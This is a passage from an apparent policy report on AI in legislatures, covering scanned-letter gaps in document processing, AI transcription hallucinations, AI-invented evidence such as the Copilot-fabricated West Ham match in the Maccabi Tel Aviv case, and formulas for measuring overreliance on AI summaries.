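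Thirty of the 600 documents are handwritten letters that staff have scanned. A scan is a picture of a page, and this tool can read only text. It finds no text in the 30 files and skips them without an error message.

Of the 570 submissions that the tool reads, 285 oppose the bill, which is exactly 50%. Of the 30 letters, 24 oppose it. True opposition is therefore 309 out of 600, or 51.5%. The error equals the share of submissions that the tool missed multiplied by the difference in opposition between those it missed and those it read:

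0.05 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

Even if all 30 letters had opposed the bill, true opposition would have been only 52.5%, and if none had, it would have been 47.5%. An official who checked the tool's total against a careful hand count would probably conclude that the tool worked well.

Yet everyone who wrote by hand is missing from the committee's evidence. Some may be elderly, in prison or without a reliable internet connection. If the bill would move benefit claims online, they may be the people it affects most, and 80% of them oppose it. A committee also reads submissions for facts and arguments rather than to count votes, and a single letter can describe a problem that nobody else has noticed. If 20 of the letters describe villages without broadband and only four other submissions mention the subject, the tool will report that four people raised the concern when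 24 did.

Counting files may not reveal missing text, because the tool opened all 600 submissions and may list every one as processed. It is better to number each submission on arrival, record its page count, and compare that with the number of pages from which the tool extracted text. Any file that yields almost no words then goes to a person or to software that converts images of writing into text. That software can misread handwriting, so its output needs checking too. Long files also need checking, since a tool with a length limit might read only the first 20 pages of a 90-page report and count it as done. At the end, each of the 600 numbers should appear once, with either a result or a reason for leaving the submission out.

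Checking documents against a list can miss gaps if the list itself is incomplete. The American Governance Institute, a US nonprofit, recently tried to match more than 3,000 reports that federal agencies must send to Congress with more than 1,000 records in GPO's online collection. According to the Congressional Data Coalition, most of the required reports had no match in the collection, and 395 reports in the collection were missing from the House's list of what agencies owed. Some of these gaps may be failed matches rather than lost reports, because there is no common data standard. Reconciliation is much easier for a committee that numbers its own mail.

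### Official texts for AI tools

Some publishers now connect AI tools directly to their collections, which cuts out much of the downloading and copying. The Government Publishing Office (GPO) announced a public preview of such a connection on 22 January 2026. It links language models to GovInfo, GPO's online repository, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to outside data and tools. When a user asks a chatbot set up with this connection about a bill, for example, the chatbot searches GovInfo and receives current text and details about the document. Any model that makes the same request gets the same response, according to GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*.

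The collection itself has strong protection. According to the Government Publishing Office's *Digital Preservation*, the agency keeps at least two archival copies in separate locations and checks its files for changes. In 2018 it became the first US organisation certified under an international standard for trustworthy digital repositories.

GPO signs its PDFs, but its announcement does not mention any signature on the text that a chatbot receives, so it is less clear how far that assurance extends to the model's copy. Anyone who needs proof that a passage is authentic should still open the signed PDF. The model can also misread an accurate text, and the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2025) notes that GPO cannot control the quality of the interpretation. A chatbot may also answer from its training data without searching GovInfo, so users should check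 which document, if any, it retrieved.

Early evidence suggests that direct connections help. In a US government pilot, MCP connections improved AI systems' accuracy in retrieving data by 95% (Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, 2026, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data*). The announcement does not give the starting accuracy. If the figure is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 50% to 97.5% or from 10% to 19.5%. The pilot also used federal open data, which may be easier to search than legislation.

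In the UK, the Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) reports on work with The National Archives, which publishes the country's legislation. The partners let 40 lawyers, officials, data scientists and engineers test the Archives' legal data through MCP and found a "significant positive difference" in the quality of AI output, but published no figures. They judged the data almost ready for AI use. They decided against building their own chatbot because large technology companies were already working on this, and saw more value in developing ways to test whether AI answers are trustworthy. The UK Parliament completed its own MCP trial on parliamentary data in December 2025.

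Third parties can also build tools that connect AI models to legislation. Pkg Stats' *legislation-gov-uk-mcp* describes one for UK legislation, warning that it is an independent project and telling users to verify its results on the official website. The text may be authentic at its source, but third-party code processes it before it reaches the model. A legislature that uses such a tool should record the tool's name and version as part of the document's provenance, the history of its origin and handling.

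### Old laws, late amendments and missing annexes

A consolidated law combines an act with its later amendments in a single text. The Open Data Institute's *Legislation.gov.uk* explains that keeping one current takes a lot of human work because a new act often changes many older ones. Suppose an official website is three months behind and lacks a recent amendment. The publisher can certify that the text is authentic, but only someone who knows the task can decide whether it is complete. A researcher who asks what the law is today needs the missing amendment, while a dispute about events last year may call for the old version rather than today's.

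The consolidated texts of EU laws on the EU's legal website have no legal effect. The authentic versions are the original act and each amending act in the Official Journal. A researcher could reasonably give an AI tool the consolidated text, which is much easier to follow, and then check any quotation against the Official Journal.

A bill without its latest amendment is also incomplete, at least for anyone about to vote on it. For a few hours after a committee meeting, there may be no complete text, only the printed bill and the agreed amendments. The aide then has to give the AI tool both and ask it to combine them, which adds another chance of error. Software designed for comparing texts can help with related work. The US House's comparative print suite, now available to all its members, shows a bill's proposed changes within the text of existing law and accepts uploaded drafts.

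It can be hard to tell whether an annex matters before reading it. A spending annex is needed to summarize a bill's costs, but it could also affect the answer to a question about who appoints a regulator, if a footnote moves the regulator's budget, and with it the appointment, to another ministry. The safest approach is to treat every annex that the bill mentions as required. If staff leave one out on purpose, they should note this at the top of the summary.

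### When an AI transcript becomes the official record

A transcript fits the definition less neatly because the original is a sound recording, so the software had no written record to overwrite. GPO's authentication policy defines an official version as one that "has been approved by someone with authority", which suggests a workable rule. A machine's draft can become the official record after an editor has checked it against the recording and the responsible official has approved it, provided the legislature keeps the recording. If the legislature publishes the draft unchecked and deletes the audio, AI output has replaced the original and nobody can prove that the transcript left out a word such as "not".

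The IPU's *AI transcription in parliaments* (2025), a guide for small and medium-sized legislatures, recommends most of this. Trained editors correct the draft against the audio, then a senior editor or equivalent checks the final text against the audio again. The guide's archiving step covers transcripts but does not mention recordings, a serious omission if a member later disputes the text.

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found errors in every automatic transcript it examined. They affected around 10% of the content, although the software transcribed most of the speech correctly for most speakers. The usual measure, word error rate, divides the number of words the software replaced, dropped or inserted by the number of words spoken. It counts every word equally, so dropping "not" from a 10,000-word debate gives the same error rate, 0.01%, as dropping "um". The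 study concentrated on replaced words and did not systematically assess how dropped words changed the meaning, so it offers little guidance on errors such as a missing "not" in a minister's statement.

Speech recognition software also invents text. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) distinguishes these hallucinations from ordinary errors, such as confusing two words that sound alike. Hallucinations are probably harder for an editor to spot, because an invented sentence can read well, while a misheard word often looks odd.

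Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 1% of transcriptions by Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, contained material with no basis in the audio. Roughly 38% of those cases involved potentially harmful or misleading statements. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises this research and reports that recordings with long pauses had higher rates. It also describes a test by Barański and colleagues in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. On difficult audio, *HALAS* (2026) found hallucinations in 21.4% to 43.8% of samples, depending on the system.

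A chamber with good microphones and practised speakers should do much better, but chambers also have long pauses, for instance during votes. Chile's Chamber of Deputies uses Whisper to transcribe its sittings in real time. Editors receive a new batch of text every 10 minutes, add the speakers' names and merge it into the record, which the chamber can publish the same day. Invented phrases tend to repeat. In *HALAS*, each system's 10 most frequent phrases accounted for an average of 55% of its hallucinations, and the top 30 for 75%. Software could flag these phrases, but an editor should listen to the recording before deleting any, because a "thank you" after a long silence might be real.

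A transcript can record the right words but attribute them to the wrong speaker. The IPU calls speaker identification the most complex technical challenge in transcription. In Canada and Estonia, staff note who is speaking and when. Bahrain and Brazil train software on members' voices, so staff don't have to take these notes, but the software can mix up members who sound alike.

This checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. Canada's House of Commons had hoped for faster transcripts and less manual work. Officials reported in *AI for Parliamentary Transcriptions* (Frappier and Evraire, 2026) that first drafts arrived sooner but needed significant validation, and that the editing effort remained high. Speakers who mixed English and French caused particular difficulty. In the same month Davies, a senior official of the UK House of Commons, wrote that her parliament knew of no other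 where automatic transcription had saved money rather than expanded services. Angola may be an exception. Its system processes an hour of audio in 10 minutes, and the National Assembly has moved its former transcribers to IT work, but the IPU's guide gives no error rate.

The UK Parliament planned a trial in autumn 2026 of AI that puts committee transcripts into the house style of Hansard, its official report, through "light-touch intelligent editing". Hansard's editors have always removed repetition and obvious slips, and they have to judge when an edit would change the meaning. With AI doing some of this editing, the draft will differ from the recording on purpose as well as by accident. Keeping the raw machine transcript alongside the recording and the published text would let an editor see which changes the software made and which a colleague made.

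## False AI-generated evidence before committees

Committees get much of their information from outside the legislature, through written submissions, official reports and witness testimony. Any of these can contain AI-generated falsehoods, and checking that a document is authentic and complete won't reveal them.

### Invented sources in Australian submissions

An Australian Senate inquiry into misinformation about climate change and energy received AI-generated misinformation. The committee published its report on 24 March 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government must fight climate disinformation, says Senate committee* (2026). It had received 247 written submissions and held 11 days of public hearings.

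Downie (2026) reports in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* that Rainforest Reserves Australia, a campaign group that opposes renewable energy, had sent the committee information about nonexistent wind farms and cited nonexistent academic articles. When journalists asked about this, the group replied with 1,500 words that it later acknowledged writing with the help of AI. Downie, a political scientist, testified to the same inquiry about organisations that obstruct climate policy, so he is hardly neutral about the group, but anyone can check whether the cited articles exist.

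An invented reference can look like the most reliable part of a submission, because readers tend to take a reference as a sign that the author has read a source. If the committee quotes the claim attached to that reference in its report, later readers will find the claim under the committee's name and may never open the submission. An AI tool that retrieves the report could repeat the claim and cite a parliament as its source.

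In an earlier Australian case, a joint committee published a submission that made false allegations against a third party. Senator Richard Colbeck described the case at a Senate hearing covered in iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*. The author had used AI for some parts of the submission, and Colbeck said the parts written without it were sound. The problem emerged only when the accused party objected that none of the alleged events had happened. The committee then withdrew the submission.

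The committee made the false allegations more harmful by publishing them. Parliamentary privilege, which generally prevents people from suing over what a committee publishes, covered the submission. Colbeck said committee staff clearly had limited capacity to check such things. Richard Pye, the Clerk of the Senate, said the contents had "seemed plausible", with no obvious warning signs.

### Two signs of AI use and what they miss

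Invented references are one sign that an author used AI. A reader can check for them by searching for each title in library catalogues and on the journal's website. A failed search doesn't prove that a reference was invented, since the author may have mistyped the title or the publisher may have deleted the page. This method also misses submissions with no references and those in which a chatbot cited a real article but misreported its findings.

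Web links can also be a sign of AI use. ChatGPT often adds a short tag to the links it gives, so that the website's owner can see where a visitor came from. People who copy the link into a submission usually copy the tag too. The tag shows that someone got the link from ChatGPT, but that person may have used it only to search, then read the article and written the whole submission themselves. The tag is also easy to delete, and it won't reveal the use of other chatbots.

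Neither tagged links nor invented references can give a count of all AI use. Suppose people used a chatbot to help write 200 of the submissions to a committee. Thirty of these contain tagged links and 12 contain invented references, including five that also contain tagged links. A search for both signs would find 30 + 12 − 5 = 37 submissions, fewer than one in five of the 200. The 12 with invented references contain something false, but the other 25 may be entirely accurate.

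Pye hoped that a trial of Microsoft Copilot might lead to a way of flagging AI-generated passages as submissions arrived. But a committee mostly needs to know whether a passage is true, and even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would not establish that.

### A football match that never took place

The best-documented case of false AI-generated evidence reaching a parliament began with a British police force. Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council convened a safety advisory group, a panel of public bodies and other partners that advises on safety at sports grounds. On 16 October the group followed a recommendation from West Midlands Police and decided that Maccabi's fans could not attend.

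That day the Prime Minister called the decision wrong, and the group arranged to reconsider it on 24 October. The police wrote a risk report for that meeting. It said that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

There was no such match. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) set out the preliminary findings of the police inspectorate, which he led at the time. One interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

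Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, gave MPs an account of the search that left out Copilot. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said that an officer had found nothing relevant about Maccabi in the national system for football officers and had then searched online for the club's last match in the UK. The national lead for football policing explained that the system had no entry because nobody had recorded any incidents at Maccabi's earlier matches. The empty result was therefore useful evidence that earlier visits had gone smoothly. Paul Kohler, an MP on the committee, suggested that the officer should have stopped searching at that point.

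Police commanders may have had the research containing the false match for weeks. Mike O'Hara, an assistant chief constable, testified that the online research went to the first planning meeting of senior commanders. The earliest such meeting that Cooke reviewed was on 17 September, more than five weeks before the group received the written report.

### From the police to Parliament

The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee asked Guildford about the match on 1 December 2025. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that the match came from an AI search. The committee called him back on 6 January 2026, and he said, "We do not use AI." When the chair asked whether the officer had used Google's AI function, he replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. O'Hara also said nobody had used AI.

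Guildford corrected this in a letter on 12 January. He wrote that the match "arose as result of a use of Microsoft Copilot", as quoted in Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision to ban Maccabi*. He said he had learned this while the force was responding to the inspectorate, and he apologised. He has since retired.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), published on 22 February, concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled MPs. Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told Guildford or O'Hara about it. By 6 January, however, others in the force knew, and MPs had already asked Guildford about AI once. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The JC reported that an ethics panel had questioned the force about its use of AI weeks before the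 false match went into the force's report, which gave him some reason to be curious.

Parliament thus received false information about how the police had used AI, along with some of the AI's output. The committee saw confidential evidence that several key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match, in Amsterdam in November 2024, came from a Copilot query. Senior officers repeated these inaccurate claims in their testimony. MPs had no Copilot document to examine and heard the claims from officers who appeared to believe them.

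### What Copilot caused

The false match appeared in the report for 24 October, eight days after the group had decided to ban the fans, so the dates don't support describing it as an AI error "behind" that decision, as Computing's headline did. The match may have helped the police defend the ban when the group reconsidered it. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, or IOPC (2026), wrote that the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the decision, which can be true only of the decision to keep the ban.

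Other AI-generated material did arrive in time. On 9 October the group's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale, and a commander replied by letter the next day. The Home Affairs Committee found that some of the letter's questionable information about Amsterdam came from an AI search. Cooke also found inaccuracies in the letter, but the false match is the only error he linked to Copilot. The police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their oral briefing on 16 October, but Cooke thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

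Copilot may therefore have contributed to the original decision, but probably not much. The police already preferred a ban when the group met on 7 October. A review by the UK Football Policing Unit identified the police's account of events in Amsterdam as the "tipping point". The police had discussed those events with Dutch commanders by video on 1 October.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the 24 October report. The table shows six of them. Only the first has a confirmed AI origin.

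| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match | Copilot |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 | A police estimate, according to Guildford |
| Over 200 fans had links to the Israeli army | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact | Unclear |
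| Fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal | Unclear, possibly an AI search |
| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report mentioned an assault on one driver | Unclear |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss | Unclear |

### What people caused

Cooke concluded that the police had been influenced by confirmation bias, favouring evidence for what they already believed. The Home Secretary told the Commons that the force had consulted Dutch police but not police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and with less trouble (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This bias could explain why officers accepted exaggerated claims about Amsterdam, whether a person or a chatbot had produced them.

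It is a weaker explanation for the West Ham error. The sentence Cooke quoted gave only an opponent, a competition and a date, and did not make Maccabi's fans look any worse. The published evidence doesn't show whether somebody trusted Copilot because it was a machine, which would be automation bias, or just didn't bother to check.

The police also destroyed evidence that could have resolved the dispute about Amsterdam, though this did not involve AI. Nobody recorded the video meeting with the Dutch commanders. The chief inspector who attended took handwritten notes, turned them into an email that he sent on 9 October, and disposed of the notes. The Dutch police later denied much of what the force attributed to them, and neither Cooke nor the MPs could establish exactly what they had said.

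The errors got through because several checks were missing. Some of the material in the 24 October report had not passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report. Members of the safety advisory group could have compared the claims about Amsterdam with official Dutch reports. The Home Affairs Committee found that the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it later had to ask for more justification.

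The match did carry risks. Some Maccabi fans had caused disorder in Amsterdam before local people attacked Israeli supporters, and in September the police received intelligence that people in Birmingham planned to arm themselves. A careful report might still have recommended a ban. People made every decision in this case, so a rule that only required a human decision would have changed nothing.

Without Copilot, the group would probably still have banned the fans, based on much the same exaggerated account. But the false match would not have appeared in the report, and Guildford would not have had to correct his testimony about AI. A basic search of West Ham's past results would also have kept the match out of the report.

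In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

### What committees can do

A committee could require everyone who submits evidence to disclose what they used AI for and who checked the result. A simple yes or no would be of little use, because it would not distinguish a spelling check from a chatbot's account of a riot. Whoever prepared the document should answer, since Guildford was asked directly and gave a wrong answer that he apparently believed.

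Disclosure also depends on honesty. In the Swedish study of parliamentary motions, no politician had disclosed the AI-written text that the researchers detected. If staff check only the submissions that mention AI, people who disclose their AI use get more scrutiny than those who do not disclose it. Staff can avoid this by checking a random sample of all submissions.

Checking references on receipt doesn't rely on anyone's honesty, but it takes time. Suppose a submission has 20 references, four of them invented. An official who checks five at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one invented reference:

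1 − (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16) ≈ 0.72.

If only one reference is invented, the chance of finding it falls to 25%. At three minutes per reference, checking five references in each of 600 submissions would take 150 hours, or about four weeks' work for one person. A committee could instead check a smaller sample of submissions. To protect its own report, it could then check every reference in the submissions it intends to quote. For 40 submissions with 20 references each, this would take another 40 hours.

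Even when a cited article exists, the author may have misreported it, so staff should open the source of any claim that matters to the committee's findings. They should ask for a source where none is given. Checking references would have missed the West Ham match if the police report gave no reference for it.

When staff find a false reference in a submission, labelling the submission is often better than withdrawing it. The committee can keep it online with a note at the top that says which references could not be found and whether the author has replied. Members may already have relied on the submission, and removing it would hide what they read. Withdrawing a submission is more appropriate when it makes false accusations, as in the earlier Australian case. Even then, the committee should keep a copy in its records and correct any report that cited the submission.

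A committee can also recall a witness, as the Home Affairs Committee did with Guildford, but he repeated his denial in stronger terms. The inspectorate uncovered the truth through work that included 20 interviews and about 200 documents. A committee that doubts a claim could ask the person who did the research for a written statement, along with the saved chat or search history if it exists. It should ask early, before anyone deletes the record.

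### The burden on people with few resources

Pye warned against dismissing AI-assisted submissions without considering them. He pointed out that the technology helps people who lack the tools to put their views to parliament. Someone who struggles with written English may have a lot to tell a committee about disability benefits and no one to help write it down. A form full of questions about AI could put that person off, and a public label could humiliate someone who made an honest mistake.

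This is a good objection to strict rules for everyone, but it is much weaker for a police force, a government department or a trade association. These bodies have staff who can check a report, and committees tend to give their evidence more weight. A committee could require such bodies to name the person who verified each factual claim, and ask private citizens only to say briefly how they used AI.

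Many submissions from citizens don't need references. The Parliament of Australia advises people to highlight their own perspective and generally to write no more than four or five pages. It also says that people who can't write a submission can dictate one to a phone or computer. A person who describes a year without broadband is giving first-hand evidence, and using a chatbot to tidy the grammar does little harm if the person reads the result before sending it.

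Committees can also make honest mistakes easy to correct. Staff could write to the author privately, allow two weeks for a correction and publish the corrected version with a short note. They could save public criticism for people who refuse to correct an error or who keep sending invented sources. This would still take staff time, and a small parliament might manage it only for the submissions it plans to quote.

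Members might still unfairly take an AI-assisted submission less seriously even if every word is true, which gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. A rule that authors must be able to produce every source they cite avoids much of this problem, because it applies equally to people who use AI and people who don't. It would have applied to Rainforest Reserves Australia's missing articles without anyone having to prove where they came from.

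### Rules adopted so far

The Australian Senate's rules for processing submissions apply however a submission was written. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Select Committee on Information Integrity on Climate Change and Energy* page, the rules protect submitters' personal details, give submitters parliamentary privilege and keep submissions within the inquiry's terms of reference. They also give a right of reply to anyone a submission criticises. This helps people a chatbot has falsely accused, but an invented article about wind farms may not accuse anyone, in which case nobody has a reason to reply.

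The Senate's checklist asks authors whether they have addressed the terms of reference, summarised a long submission, supplied contact details and explained any request for confidentiality. It could easily also ask whether they have opened every source. The department that runs Australia's parliamentary services has introduced a pop-up warning that tells parliamentary staff to enter only public information into tools like ChatGPT and check the results carefully. The warning does not address what outsiders send in.

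In the UK, the inspectorate's final report recommends more specific rules for safety advisory groups, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). Members would declare where they have used AI, and a person would always verify AI-generated material. The inspectorate asks the UK Resilience Academy to publish guidance on this by the end of 2026. It also wants chief constables to introduce robust quality checks on any intelligence or risk assessment prepared with AI. A parliamentary committee could adopt the declaration and verification rules almost unchanged.

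The groups' national guidance was already being rewritten. *Safety Advisory Groups (SAGs) update* (Crabb, 2026) lists new requirements to declare political interests, a process for escalating difficult cases and training for chairs. These changes respond to other failures in Birmingham, where councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the group.

West Midlands Police has also barred AI from similar intelligence work. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) tells officers to check the source, sense and impact of anything Copilot produces. It also bans the use of Copilot for material that forms part of the evidential process, unless the force has specifically approved that use. It is unclear whether a report to a safety advisory group, or a briefing for a chief constable about to face MPs, would count as evidential.

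The Home Affairs Committee made five recommendations after its inquiry, covering the force's relations with the Jewish community, its culture of transparency, guidance for safety advisory groups, politicians' membership of those groups and government intervention in major matches. None would require witnesses to disclose to Parliament that they had used AI.

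## What overreliance is and how to measure it

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Someone at West Midlands Police overrelied on Copilot by passing on details of a West Ham match that the tool had invented. Underreliance means rejecting or altering output that is correct. If an AI summary correctly says that a tax starts in April and a clerk changes the month to July, the clerk has underrelied on the tool.

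### Problems that resemble overreliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. This distinguishes it from several related problems, each of which can occur without overreliance.

| Term | Meaning | Example without overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Using AI often | An aide summarises every bill with AI and corrects every error |
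| Trust | Expecting AI to do well | A researcher trusts the tool but checks each figure out of habit |
| Automation bias | Favouring a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own checking | A clerk believes the tool over a colleague's notes, and the tool happens to be right |
| Loss of skill | Getting worse at a task through lack of practice | An editor can no longer transcribe quickly but still catches the software's errors |
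| Dependence on a supplier | Being unable to work without one company's product | A chamber's transcripts are accurate but stop when the supplier switches off its model |

Overreliance can also occur without any of these problems, as when someone who rarely uses AI pastes in a wrong figure because a briefing is due in ten minutes. But the problems can reinforce each other over time. A researcher who has not read a bill closely for two years will probably catch fewer errors in a bill summary.

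The remedies differ too. Fitsilis and colleagues suggest that parliaments worried about relying on a foreign company could consider open-source or national models on secure infrastructure. That would reduce dependence on a supplier, but staff could still believe a model that misreads clause 87, even if it runs on parliament's own servers.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines users as over-reliant when they trust AI that performs worse than they would, and under-reliant when they fail to use AI that performs better. Suppose 15% of a clerk's own summaries contain errors, compared with 10% of the tool's. By this definition, the clerk is right to use the tool, even if the clerk catches none of its errors. The comparison helps a legislature decide whether to adopt a tool, but to find out whether staff catch the tool's errors, the legislature has to count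 the errors they accept.

### Two formulas and 200 bill summaries

Each kind of mistake has its own rate:

Overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

Underreliance rate = correct outputs rejected or altered / all correct outputs

Suppose an AI tool writes 200 bill summaries and 20 of them contain a material error, meaning one that could change what a member says or does. A reviewer corrects 12 of the 20 and misses eight. The reviewer also changes something right to something wrong in nine of the 180 good summaries.

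Overreliance = 8/20 = 40%

Underreliance = 9/180 = 5%

Final error rate = (8 + 9)/200 = 8.5%

Without review, the error rate would have been 10%. The reviewer caught most of the errors but also spoiled some of the good summaries. Because good summaries outnumbered bad ones nine to one, review reduced the error rate by only 1.5 percentage points.

The correct summaries that reviewers spoil are easy to overlook. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives the accuracy of reviewed work as 1 − p(1 − q), where p is the AI's error rate and q is the share of errors the reviewer catches. This formula assumes that reviewers never damage good work. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, it gives an accuracy of 96%, but the true figure in this example is 91.5% because reviewers also spoil some correct summaries.

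A reviewer who rejects a correct AI summary and writes another correct one has wasted time but has not misled anyone. This still counts as underreliance, so a legislature should separately record how many of the summaries that reviewers altered ended up wrong.

It also has to decide what to count. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that measures based on accepting or rejecting an answer work poorly for language models, because a long answer can be partly right. If each of the 200 summaries contains ten claims, and each faulty summary contains one wrong claim, there are 20 wrong claims and 1,980 correct ones. Overreliance is still 40%, but underreliance falls from 5% to about 0.5% if the reviewer changed only one claim in each correct summary they wrongly altered. Counting claims also misses omissions, since a summary that leaves out an exemption contains no claim about it. It is usually better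 for a legislature to count whole summaries and check each one against a list of the points it should cover.

To use the formulas, somebody must know which outputs are wrong. A second person can check a sample independently, or an auditor can plant known errors. Some researchers instead ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used a multi-step procedure, usually this one. They give an alternative formula that divides the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

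That method isolates the AI's influence better, because a clerk might have misread the clause the same way without AI. But clerks who use AI to save time don't write their own summary first, so a legislature would rarely have the data. Neither method shows why a person accepted an error, so a reviewer who checked eight claims and missed the ninth gets the same score as one who never opened the bill.

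### Why usage figures and trust surveys fall short

A legislature can easily find out how many staff have an AI licence, how often they use it and how much of its output they keep, but none of these figures measures overreliance or underreliance. The reviewer in the example left 179 of the 200 summaries unchanged, including eight with missed errors and 171 good ones. A second reviewer who missed all 20 errors and spoiled 21 good summaries would also leave 179 unchanged, but would have an overreliance rate of 100% and a final error rate of 20.5%.

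Counting corrections has the same weakness, since both reviewers changed 21 summaries. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in EU institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests tracking both how often people override a system and the share of errors they detect. The two reviewers would differ only on the second measure.

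Time saved can be even more misleading. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft containing two wrong figures. One checks it against the sources, fixes both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. An office that measures only time saved would praise the second analyst.

The surveys that WFD recommends don't fill the gap. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the studies they reviewed also asked for people's impressions, such as confidence or trust, but concluded that such answers don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Surveys can still help explain a high overreliance rate. If staff say they doubt the summaries but have no time to check them, training staff to be more sceptical probably won't help much.

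### What happens when the tool improves

Suppose the supplier improves the tool, so that only four of the next 200 summaries contain a material error, and the reviewer catches one of them. Overreliance rises from 40% to 75%, yet missed errors fall from eight to three. The table also shows what happens if the reviewer keeps spoiling good summaries at the same rate.

| | Original tool | Improved tool |
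|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a material error | 20 | 4 |
| Errors missed | 8 | 3 |
| Overreliance rate | 40% | 75% |
| Good summaries spoiled | 9 | About 10 |
| Final error rate with review | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| Error rate without review | 10% | 2% |

Members get more accurate summaries than before, but the summaries would be more accurate still without review. In practice, the reviewer might spoil fewer than ten accurate summaries. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that as targets become rarer, people labelling images miss a larger share of them but also raise fewer false alarms. Even so, a reviewer who catches only one error and spoils two accurate summaries does more harm than good.

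For members, the most important measure is the number of material errors in the summaries they receive, whoever introduced them. A legislature should also consider how serious the errors are, since three missed errors about who can be sent to prison could be worse than eight about reporting deadlines.

The overreliance rate is a poor target on its own, because a reviewer can lower it just by being more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people spot things such as faint sounds, separates suspicion from skill. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI output. Skill, written d′, is the gap between the share of errors a reviewer corrects and the share of good items the reviewer changes, after converting each share to a distance from the middle of a bell curve (z):

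d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.05) ≈ 0.25 + 1.64 ≈ 1.9.

Suppose a reviewer with the same d′ is more suspicious of the original tool's summaries and catches 16 of the 20 errors. Overreliance drops to 20%, but the reviewer also changes about 26 of the 180 good summaries. If all 26 end up wrong, the final error rate is (4 + 26)/200 = 15%, compared with 10% without review. A legislature that rewards people only for catching errors therefore encourages them to be too suspicious. As a tool becomes more accurate than its reviewer, it makes sense to accept more of its output, and the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives the same result.

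The overreliance rate is more useful for judging what would happen if the tool got worse. If an update raised the error count back to 20, a reviewer who still missed 75% of errors would let 15 through, nearly twice as many as before. The reviewer might become more alert after noticing a few mistakes, but some bad summaries would already have gone out. A rate based on four errors is also very uncertain, since catching one more would have lowered it to 50%.

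People may also use a tool more when it improves. If the legislature triples its output to 600 summaries and the improved tool's error rate stays the same, the tool produces 12 errors. The reviewer misses nine of them, one more than with the original tool. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a review agency halves its error rate but receives three times as many applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

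Checking also takes time, and Lijo offers a formula for the error rate below which it is not worthwhile. This threshold is the average time needed to find an error, divided by the time lost to a missed error minus the time needed to repair one that is caught. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The improved tool's 2% error rate is above this, so its summaries are still worth checking. If a missed error wastes only 120 minutes, the threshold rises to about 4.5% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

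The formula could help an office decide whether to check routine internal summaries. It is much harder to apply to a vote, because nobody can measure the harm of a mistaken vote in minutes. It also leaves out cases where reviewers make a good summary worse, so it overstates the benefit of checking.

### "A person reviews the output, so the output is safe"

Legislatures often offer human review as a reason to accept AI. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) observes that calls for more human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures. The argument that AI output is safe because a person reviews it depends on unstated premises, including that the reviewer has time, knowledge, access to the sources, a reason to doubt the output and the authority to reject it.

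The following three reviewers are hypothetical. A clerk has forty AI summaries to approve by the end of the day. A new member without staff uses AI summaries to prepare for committee meetings. An experienced member must vote this afternoon, using a summary that party leaders sent round, on a 900-page bill that nobody in the chamber has read.

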